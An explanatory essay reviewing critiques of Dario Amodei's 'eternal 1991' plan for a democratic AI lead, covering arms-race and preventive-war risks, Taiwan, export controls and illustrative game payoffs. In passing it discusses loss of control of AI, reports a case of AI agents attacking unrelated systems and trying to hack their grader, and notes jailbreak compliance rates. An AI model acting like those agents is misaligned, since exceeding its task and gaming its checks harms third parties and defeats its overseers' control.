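# Critiques of Amodei's "eternal 1991" from arms-control and US-China cooperation advocates

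## What did Amodei propose, and who objected?

"Eternal 1991" is Dario Amodei's phrase for a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He used the phrase in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about curing disease and ending poverty. In a few paragraphs on war and government, he proposes that a coalition of democracies get clearly ahead of everyone else in AI and use that lead to win over the rest of the world.

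Advocates of arms control and US-China cooperation object that seeking such a lead could start a race or a war, that it displaces agreements that would make AI safer for everyone, and that a state with so much power may not stay democratic. Some respond to Amodei by name. Others criticize the broader view that the US must reach the most powerful AI before China does. Amodei's plan is one version of that view, with some features of its own.

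### The passage

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that outperforms top human experts in most fields and can run as millions of copies. He expects it to improve human health almost automatically, but he doesn't expect the same for peace or democracy. AI can help either side in a conflict, and it looks likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which are tools of autocrats. He therefore argues that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to keep autocracies from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside autocratic countries.

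His "current guess" at how to get there is what he calls an "entente strategy". It has these parts:

1. A coalition of democracies seeks a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one".
2. The coalition secures its own supply chain and scales quickly, which in practice means training larger models on more chips as fast as it can.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and to the machines that make them.
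4. It uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority". This is the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to a widening circle of countries, in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. This is the carrot.
6. The remaining adversaries grow isolated, until they do better by taking the same bargain. They give up competing, receive the benefits and avoid a fight with a superior foe.

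Amodei writes that if all this works, democracies may be able to turn their AI superiority into "a durable advantage", with the "eternal 1991" as the optimistic result.

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, leaving the United States without a military equal. Around that time, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy had won for good, a thesis he called the end of history. Amodei writes earlier in the essay that this final triumph "hasn't happened yet", and that free trade did not liberalise China as American policymakers had expected. The word "eternal" is therefore important, because the advantage of 1991 did not last. Amodei also calls his carrot "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme through which the US shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that pledged to use it peacefully.

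Anders Corr, a political analyst who supports the plan, was struck by the incentive it offers China. People had long discussed military AI as a deterrent, but Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, knew of no earlier proposal to offer the benefits of AI in exchange for peace and then use the same technology to defeat censorship. Corr also specifies terms that Amodei leaves open. Beijing would get AI-enhanced goods and services only if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea.

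Amodei also wants democracies to "win the information war" by supplying information and AI services that autocracies cannot block. He imagines an AI in everyone's pocket with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia. For the Chinese Communist Party, the already demanding terms of the bargain would therefore also include steady pressure on its own hold on power.

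Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed terms that rivals could accept more easily than Amodei's. In 2024 he made an influential case for an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at almost every cognitive task. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he has the US wait until it is clearly winning and then offer China a deal: a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs. Amodei's plan contains no such guarantee, which gives a rival government less reason to yield.

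Amodei writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and that the strategy would need extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick. Since he already accepts that the plan might fail, a critic has to show that trying it is worse than the alternatives.

### How a temporary lead becomes a lasting one

The October 2024 essay does not explain how this step would work, and one of its footnotes counts against it. In that footnote, Amodei writes that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the effect "will be smaller than you might imagine", because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

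In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at lower cost, Amodei explained how the US might gain a lasting lead in AI. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he estimated that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be bipolar, but he did not expect that balance to hold, since China could direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses and might take "a commanding lead". If China could not get them, only the US and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while, and the world would be unipolar. He said it was unclear whether the unipolar world would last, but a temporary lead might become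 durable because AI systems can eventually help make even smarter ones.

Amodei therefore proposed export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. He considered them the only thing that could keep millions of chips out of China. He reasoned that smugglers could fairly easily hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but not ten or a hundred billion. In a footnote, he wrote that the aim was to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should have AI's scientific and medical benefits.

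Amadori and colleagues describe the feedback loop the argument relies on. Once AI does most AI research, the pace of progress depends on how good one's AI already is, so the leader improves faster than the follower. Even a small lead then grows until nobody can close it.

This requires more than rapid progress. If two countries' AI doubles in capability every year and one country starts six months behind, it will still be six months behind ten years later. The lead grows only if being ahead makes the leader improve faster than the follower, and the follower cannot make up the difference by copying or theft. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, criticizes the idea of an AI race. Yet in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that at some point AI will let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely and turn it into a lasting global one.

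Amodei also sees a use for a temporary lead. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, he said that if the United States and China were evenly matched at every stage, both would find it rational to keep advancing AI unless there was very strong evidence of danger.

### The coalition of June 2026

Amodei restated the plan in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It keeps most of the plan but does not use the terms "entente" or "1991". It proposes that democracies form a global coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. The members would also coordinate their safety rules, share the economic benefits and defend each other with AI-led cyberdefences and AI-powered drones.

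The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but ready to meet its standards, including rejecting AI-powered repression. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

The plan for those who stay out has changed, however. In 2024, Amodei's plan was for the worst adversaries to accept the bargain eventually. His 2026 plan is closer to the Cold War than to 1991, because it allows that some regimes may never accept and says the coalition would then put democracies in the best position "to contain and outcompete" them.

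Amodei has not lowered his estimate of the stakes. He asks the reader to picture a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture, 10 million to weapons research and so on. A nation that faced it without powerful AI, or even one "behind in AI by 3 years", could be like an army of medieval swordsmen against Second World War Marines. Amodei does not explain how he arrived at three years, which is about four times the gap he estimated in the DeepSeek essay, where he judged the Chinese company's model to be close to American models seven to ten months older. The comparison therefore describes a lead that democracies would first have to build. Anthropic argues for building that lead, and for still tighter export controls, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028.

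### Where the word "entente" comes from

An entente is an understanding between states that is looser than a formal alliance, like the one that linked France, Russia and Britain before the First World War. Amodei took the term from RAND, an American policy research institute. In a footnote, he credits it to a RAND paper of that name, which had not yet come out and which he considered broadly similar to his own plan. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the first prominent critic of the passage, also credits RAND with the term in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Tegmark cites no RAND document, so he may have taken the attribution from Amodei.

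The RAND paper "Entente Strategy" seems never to have come out under that title. Amodei's footnote still listed it as forthcoming in September 2026, almost two years after the essay, and no RAND publication with that title is known. RAND could have published the same ideas under another title. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes six archetypal strategies for the United States, but its abstract does not mention an entente.

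When RAND researchers use the word "entente", it means nearly the opposite of what Amodei means by it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a crisis exercise in which participants advised the US president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within twelve months. They then learned that an American company believed it had crossed that threshold and wanted government support. The participants who worried most about safety were willing to sacrifice some advantage over China to reach "an entente with China". This suggests that the strategy is better attributed to Amodei than to RAND.

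### Four premises

For the plan to end where Amodei hopes, four things have to be true:

- A decisive lead is attainable.
- Rivals will tolerate the lead or yield to it.
- The leader will keep control of its AI.
- The leader will stay democratic.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the standard term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. The May 2025 essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* examines the case for racing, starting with whether any AI technology could give a superpower such an advantage. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, doubts that the advantage would come quickly. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he points out that armies and economies have to reorganise before a new technology makes them stronger. If that takes ten years or more, a head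 start of a year or two in building the models matters much less. Ding adds that export controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips.

The objection about races and wars challenges the premise that rivals will tolerate the lead or yield. It draws on the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to make itself safer make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. At the extreme, a rival might launch a preventive attack to stop another state from gaining an advantage it fears. The premise that the lead would last forever weakens the premise that rivals will accept it, because the more convincing the case for a permanent lead, the stronger a rival's reason to act before that lead exists.

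Tegmark disputes the premise that people will be able to control the AI they build. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because he thinks they will learn to build human-level AI before they learn to control it. A related objection is that racing crowds out safety, whereas agreements between the rivals could buy time to solve the control problem. Amadori and colleagues distinguish two camps of experts by their views on control. Both camps expect superintelligence to arrive soon and to be overwhelmingly powerful. One believes that its operators will stay in charge, while the other expects loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. Amodei does not deny that danger, and Tegmark notes that he and Amodei disagree only about how likely it is.

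Critics also argue that a democratic government with overwhelming AI power would escape the checks that make it democratic. Amodei shares this worry and proposes civil-liberties safeguards. Current Affairs, an American left-wing magazine, is blunter in its attack on a later Amodei essay about the risks of AI. It calls his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and it regards the US military, under its present commander, as a threat in its own right.

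Some of the premises matter more than others. If the leader stopped being democratic, there would be no eternal 1991, but part of Amodei's defensive case would still hold, because other countries would have reason to fear an autocracy with a monopoly on powerful AI. If the leader lost control of its AI, both the hope of an eternal 1991 and the defensive case would fail.

### The critics

Three critics cited repeatedly below answer Amodei by name. Tegmark, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the passage at length and predicts the strategy will lead to an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother. Stefan Bauschard is a debate coach who writes about AI and education. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a race between the US and China goes wrong.

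The critics of the wider strategy include Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, and the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who defend international cooperation and reject the claim that a country does best by racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh examines the rhetoric of the race and how far it matches reality. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, is one of the critics of American policy towards China's AI industry. They argue, as in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, that the US approach risks conflict between the two countries and disrupts progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

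Cankaya and Krys (2024) published *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power and benefit sharing* in October, the same month as Amodei's essay. They present it as a response to Aschenbrenner and his "accelerationist national ambitions", so it belongs with the critiques of the wider strategy rather than the direct replies to Amodei. They want countries to share power over AI as well as its benefits, whereas Amodei's coalition would offer outsiders the benefits but keep the power.

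## Would seeking a decisive lead provoke an arms race or a war?

Critics who expect the pursuit of a lasting lead to end in a race or a war reason roughly as follows:

1. The United States and its allies declare that they want military superiority through AI and hope to keep it for good.
2. China's leaders believe that the plan could succeed.
3. They conclude that they can still prevent it, but that before long they won't be able to.
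4. So they race to get there first, sabotage the American projects, or attack.

In most arms races, the side that is behind can hope to catch up, so it is under less pressure to act. The Soviet Union, with some help from spies in the Manhattan Project, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. But if the leader's AI keeps building better AI, waiting only widens the gap. A government that expects an "eternal" defeat may find even a war with poor odds acceptable.

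The leading state's promises of good behaviour would do little to prevent a war. In *Against racing to AGI*, a critique of the wider strategy, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider preventive war particularly plausible when the leading state cannot credibly commit in advance to not using its AI for domination. Once it had won, nobody could hold it to its word. Even the guarantee of noninterference that Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China would have this problem.

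Chinese officials pay attention to what Amodei writes. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the improvement of AI while preserving the American lead. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). One Chinese researcher, Liu Shaoshan, said that once people describe AI as settling national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". These statements show the ministry treating an American executive's essay as a guide to American intentions, but they are weak evidence of private fear, because Beijing has its own reasons to complain about chip controls.

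### Why the case for racing is also a case for attacking

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) write that advocates of an American project give China and Russia clear reason to worry, and they quote Amodei's "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991" as an example. But they criticize the whole idea of a US race to superintelligence. They adopt two assumptions from people who want to race, that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments understand what is at stake and put their own survival first. They then ask what a rival government would do if both were true.

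A decisive military advantage over China would have to include a way around its nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that is attacked can still destroy some of the attacker's cities. In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither would be tempted to strike first. An AI system that could find and disable such weapons would remove that protection. China and Russia would then have the same reason to fear an American system that Americans have to fear a Chinese one.

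Katzke and Futerman argue that China might attack the United States despite its thousands of nuclear warheads, because the attack could be limited. A rival might hit data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, expecting that Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. Having an option that seems less likely to bring full retaliation might make a strike more likely. The strike would have to come before the AI was finished. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which states that fall behind regularly end up in direct military conflict. This is modest support, since the game assumes that superintelligence is coming.

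They see three ways to race without a serious risk of war, all of them unattractive. Rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no need to race them. The project might stay secret, but its construction sites and power consumption would be hard to hide. Or rivals might believe that they could win, which requires a race so close that the leader has no time for safety. The lead would also disappear if China could steal the research, but preventing theft would give China more reason to use force.

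This is a strong argument against anyone who fully accepts both assumptions, but it is less clear whether Amodei does. He wants rivals to yield because they are isolated and have something to gain, and he doesn't propose disarming them. But he has compared a country a few years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines, which is hard to reconcile with China keeping a working nuclear deterrent.

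In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build a policy on the same reasoning. They expect rivals to sabotage any attempt at an AI monopoly, and they want governments to accept this as a form of deterrence, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assess the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that well-defended projects could become immune to covert sabotage and cyberattack, which would leave rivals with only missiles. A government might also fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that a forbidden system was training there. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats of preventive war. If Hendrycks and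 his co-authors are right, Amodei's strategy might fail without a war, because sabotage would stop the lead from becoming decisive.

### War by miscalculation

A race could also lead to war even if nobody chose a preventive war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, address the wider strategy of seeking a decisive lead, mainly Aschenbrenner's version of it. They point out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, which existing tests measure badly. Two governments could each believe they were stronger and go to war expecting to win. One might not know that the other had already broken into its military networks.

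AI also shortens the time for decisions. A weaker state that was losing ground might automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a disarming first strike would make states quick to launch in a crisis, even if no such strike was possible.

These dangers are real, but they arise in close races as well as with wide leads. Two sides are most likely to misjudge the balance of power when they are nearly equal. An obvious gap would make that mistake less likely, although it would give the weaker side more to fear.

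### Would a nuclear-armed state really attack?

There are good reasons to doubt that seeking a decisive lead would provoke a war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), two RAND researchers set out the factors that would push a state towards such an attack. Drawing on that work, Rendall and colleagues write that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and even if they took it seriously, they might not be able to destroy a rival's programme.

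This reassurance depends on leaders continuing to regard the threat as speculative. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) discusses a later version of the RAND study and says the race does make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". He says people who advise governments face an awkward choice, because explaining how powerful AI could become may itself add to the danger.

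Rendall and colleagues think that states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. In September 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. An early form of this condition may therefore already exist, but neither China nor the United States has bombed the other's data centres in response.

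The political scientist James Fearon replies differently in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks nuclear deterrents will survive advanced AI. To overcome them, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a nearly perfect defence. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at once, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide missile submarines in a large lake. Even perfect missile defence would not stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a port.

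Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Reaching advanced AI first would therefore not bring the sudden military dominance that might justify a panicked attack. He considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and worries more about what each side would fear in an intense crisis.

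If Fearon is right, a decisive lead is less likely to provoke a preventive war, but it is also less valuable. A coalition with much better AI might outproduce China and win conventional battles, but it could not force a nuclear-armed government to give up anything it considered vital. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI could still work as a carrot, but the military stick would be much weaker than "eternal 1991" suggests. Supporters of the plan can't easily promise decisive superiority while assuring Beijing that its nuclear deterrent is safe.

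Karl Mueller, writing in the same RAND volume, also points out that decisions depend on what leaders believe. Fearon could be right about the technology and China's leaders could still think he is wrong.

### Taiwan

Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, including the AI processors that TSMC makes for Nvidia. Beijing claimed the island long before superintelligence became a concern, but an American bid for AI superiority could still change its calculation about Taiwan in two ways.

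Denying China chips is one way that seeking a decisive lead could provoke a war. China has less reason to stop Taiwan's chip factories while its own companies benefit from them, as many now do. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Chinese companies obtain restricted American chips through smugglers and rent computing power in Southeast Asia. Anthropic wants to close both routes. If that worked, China would lose less from a halt in production. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one, so a halt would mainly hurt the United States, which would be using those chips to pull ahead.

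A visibly growing American lead also gives Beijing more reason to act soon. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) answers Amodei by name and cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI effort before the advantage became durable. As Bauschard presents it, the report doesn't estimate how likely this is. He concludes from it that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window".

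A Chinese strike on an American data centre might stop a project at once, but it would be an open attack on the territory of a nuclear power. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off new chips but leave installed ones running, so it would be of little use against a system months from completion and more useful against a lead that Beijing expected to grow over several years. China could also present a blockade as an internal matter, and lift it if it went badly. An invasion would be harder to reverse, and the fighting might destroy the chip factories.

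For this reason, the doubts about a direct attack on the United States are only limited reassurance about Taiwan. Beijing already has a motive to attack Taiwan, so AI would only need to affect the timing. Rendall and colleagues similarly claim only that a race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. But if China attacked, it would lose trade and ordinary chips, and it might unite the coalition that Amodei wants to build.

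### Is China racing?

Much of the case for seeking a lead assumes that China is already trying to get one, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in China's public rhetoric or in what is publicly known about its investment and use of resources. Rendall and colleagues also cite Paul Triolo, who similarly observes that China does not seem, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

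According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips partly because of a belief that the first country to reach human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have both inside knowledge and something to gain. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also has both.

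Anthropic nevertheless has evidence that China is competing hard. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. China's army has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic uses the word "race" itself, but warns that it can falsely suggest a finish line and describes a continuing contest for advantage.

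All of this can be true even if no government has a project to reach superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race was under way, citing low government investment in the most advanced systems, researchers who still moved between countries, and the many leading models that anyone could download. The last point has since weakened, as Anthropic reports that Chinese companies now seem to keep their best models private.

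China's modest spending on giant training projects is also hard to interpret. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A government without enough chips would look restrained whether or not it wanted to race. The evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that China has not visibly entered a race to superintelligence, but it can't show what China would do with ten times as many chips.

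The story could also be self-fulfilling. Advocates of racing often assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers make it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative figures, two states that hold back get 10 points each, and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. A race could therefore begin without any change in the technology if each government became sufficiently convinced that the other was racing.

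The result depends on how bad a race is. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's less lopsided payoffs, racing alone is worth as much as mutual restraint, so a state that takes its rival's behaviour as fixed never does worse by racing. Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. That seems plausible for the United States and China, which watch each other closely, but nobody has measured the effect.

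### Is a wide lead safer than a narrow one?

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression and give Beijing a reason to cooperate, and it calls a neck-and-neck race "destabilizing." In May 2026 it estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and it wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Katzke and Futerman imply that war is less likely when the race is close, because a rival that still expects to win has the least reason to attack. They still don't recommend a close race, because it would leave no time for safety.

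Both claims are hard to assess without knowing what the lead is in. Bauschard asks which capabilities Amodei means, how large the advantage would have to be, and how long it would last. He accepts that the United States must keep up with China. But one country could have the best model while the other had more robots and factories, and a ranking of models would not show which country was stronger. Anthropic mostly measures the gap in months between comparable models, and Parrack measures it in computing power. An 18-month lead in finding submarines could both deter Beijing and frighten it, while the same lead in writing software might not deter it or frighten it very much.

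Anthropic fears a close race mainly because companies and governments might neglect safety. It says less about war, and what it does say concerns a lead that already exists. The critics worry about the years in which the United States would be building that lead. Once established, the lead might deter China from attacking for other reasons, but the prospect of it might still tempt China to attack beforehand. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND volume, offers some support for moving quickly. She argues that the long period of uncertainty before human-level AI is the main danger, and that a faster and more transparent race could reduce it. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is itself dangerous.

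The most direct evidence would be how Beijing behaves as the gap changes. If China put more pressure on Taiwan or sabotaged more American laboratories after controls tightened and the American lead grew, that would support the critics, while a calmer China or one readier to negotiate would support Anthropic. Many other things affect Chinese policy, so internal documents linking the AI gap to the timing of military action would be more convincing. RAND could also rerun its crisis exercise with players as China's leaders, varying only the American lead, from three months to two years, and count how often they chose to attack.

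Several years of export controls have not provoked a Chinese attack or ended Chinese competition. But the US lead has been only months during that period, so this experience is a poor guide to how Beijing would react to a two-year lead.

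## Does seeking a lead crowd out safety through restraint and dialogue?

Seeking a lead could end badly even without an attack. Two countries that are rushing may both skip the work of making their AI controllable, and each may see an agreement with the other as a way of losing. Max Tegmark based his reply to Amodei on this danger.

### The suicide race

In *The Hopium Wars*, published in the same month as Amodei's essay, Tegmark argues in four steps:

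1. If the West races towards human-level AI, China almost certainly will too.
2. Both sides cut corners on safety to stay ahead.
3. One of them builds AI that matches people at essentially every cognitive task before anyone knows how to control it.
4. People lose control of that AI, whichever country built it.

Tegmark calls the AI race between the US and China a suicide race because both sides lose if either reaches the finish, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. In his "eternal 1984", the AI is in charge instead of any government, Chinese or American.

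The argument depends most on the third step. Engineers found it easier to build aeroplanes than mechanical birds, and Tegmark thinks researchers have likewise found it easier to build thinking machines than to understand brains. He also thinks most safety training teaches a model what not to say without changing its goals. He doesn't believe any company has a secret plan for controlling human-level AI, because a company with such a plan would want its competitors to use it too, in case one of them won the race.

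Amodei has since described evidence that supports Tegmark's view. In his September 2026 essay, he recounts an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He added that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic. So the leading companies do build agents that they can't fully control, but Amodei thinks they could learn to control them in time if they slowed down.

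### Tool AI

Tegmark instead proposes going "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use to achieve specific goals, such as self-driving cars and medical research. Each government would set safety standards for AI as it already does for medicines and aircraft, with light rules for harmless tools and strict ones for dangerous tools.

Under Tegmark's proposal, developers of human-level AI would have to give a numerical guarantee of safety. He models this on the limits for jet engines and for nuclear reactors, whose risk of a meltdown regulators require to be below one in a million per year. His rules would cover development as well as sale, since an uncontrollable system could do harm before anyone sold it. If they delayed human-level AI by a couple of decades, he would consider the wait worthwhile.

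Under the plan, the United States and China would each adopt standards in their own interest, without first signing a treaty, then harmonise them, and then press other countries to follow. Tegmark calls the result a detente.

This would largely avoid the problem of trust, but only if both governments were already convinced that uncontrolled AI would ruin them. A government that thought the danger exaggerated would have good reason to continue. It has also become harder to define a tool. Companies sell coding agents as tools, but these agents now help build the next generation of AI, so a standard that permitted every useful product might also allow the race to continue.

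### An illustrative game

A simple game with invented numbers shows where Amodei and his critics disagree. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5 points. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, and the other gets −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 0 on average. A catastrophe takes 100 points from each.

Without any risk of catastrophe, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whether the other holds back (a payoff of 10 instead of 5) or races (0 instead of −10). Both therefore race, although both would be better off if both held back.

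Now suppose that racing by one side or both brings a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1. In the last column of the table, the risk is the same but losing to an autocracy scores −100, as bad as the catastrophe.

| Outcome for one country | No risk | 10% risk | 10% risk, losing = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It races alone | 10 | −1 | −1 |
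| It holds back, the other races | −10 | −19 | −100 |
| Both race | 0 | −10 | −50.5 |

In the middle column, holding back gains a country 6 points if the other side also holds back, and loses it 9 if the other side races. Restraint is therefore the better choice when the other side is at least 60 per cent likely to hold back too. In the last column, the possible loss rises to 49.5 points and the threshold to about 89 per cent, a level of confidence that few governments have ever had in a rival.

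Amodei's strategy makes most sense to someone who fears an autocratic victory about as much as a catastrophe and thinks careful developers can keep the risk of catastrophe low. Tegmark thinks the risk is high. If the risk were 50 per cent, the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent with the milder score for losing, or about 35 per cent with a score of −100. Below a risk of about 4.5 per cent, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, even with the milder score.

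One reader commenting on Tegmark's essay thought the main question was whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism. The reader put Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent, and guessed that Amodei considered permanent authoritarianism 50 to 75 per cent likely if nobody acted to prevent it. Another reader objected to Tegmark's line that "the only winning move is not to play" and said the winning move is agreement. The game supports the second reader, because unless catastrophe is certain, a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, so it needs some assurance before it stops.

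### The lead as a buffer

In the game above, the risk is the same however far ahead one side is. Anthropic disputes this. In its May 2026 paper *2028*, it agrees with Tegmark that a close race leads to corner-cutting, because companies feel pressed to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. But it concludes that the United States should get further ahead, because with a lead of 12 to 24 months the country could spend some of that time on safety without being overtaken. If a long lead cut the risk of racing alone from 10 per cent to 3 per cent in the game, racing alone would yield 6.7, more than mutual restraint.

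Anthropic also thinks it matters who leads, because Chinese developers take less care. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed testing whether its models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a US government testing centre used a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Chinese companies also often release models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

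These large differences count against handing the lead to the Chinese companies as they are now. But the differences mostly concern misuse by people. A model that refuses to help a terrorist might still escape its developers' control, as the incidents at American companies suggest. The figures also don't show what Chinese companies would do under an agreement, or if they weren't struggling to catch up.

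One weakness of the buffer is that the lead over China belongs to several competing American companies. A company that spends six months on safety may lose its customers to an American rival long before a Chinese company catches up. Amodei recognises this in his plan for slowing down, where he asks companies in democracies to agree on limits and says that some forms of agreement would need government support.

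The lead may also be too short. In May, Anthropic put it at several months or more, whereas Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research. *2028* proposes extending the lead by slowing China down with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which here means training a model on the outputs of a stronger American one. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, points out that the supposed need for a global agreement depends on the idea that China might otherwise overtake. If Chinese companies keep up largely by copying, as Anthropic believes, they would have less to copy when the Americans slowed down, so the lead would last longer than its length in months suggests.

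### Do chip controls spoil the talks?

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and expects them to go best while the United States has a large advantage. Critics answer that the measures used to keep that advantage make agreement harder. Chinese officials who hear that their country must stay behind may see a proposal to slow down as another way to keep it there.

The reaction to Amodei's September essay fits this prediction. The essay proposed slowing AI down, but it also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them and, as Stan reports, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry responded by accusing the United States of seeking hegemony. *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the essay's warning that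 a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Among American critics, Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war and notes that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

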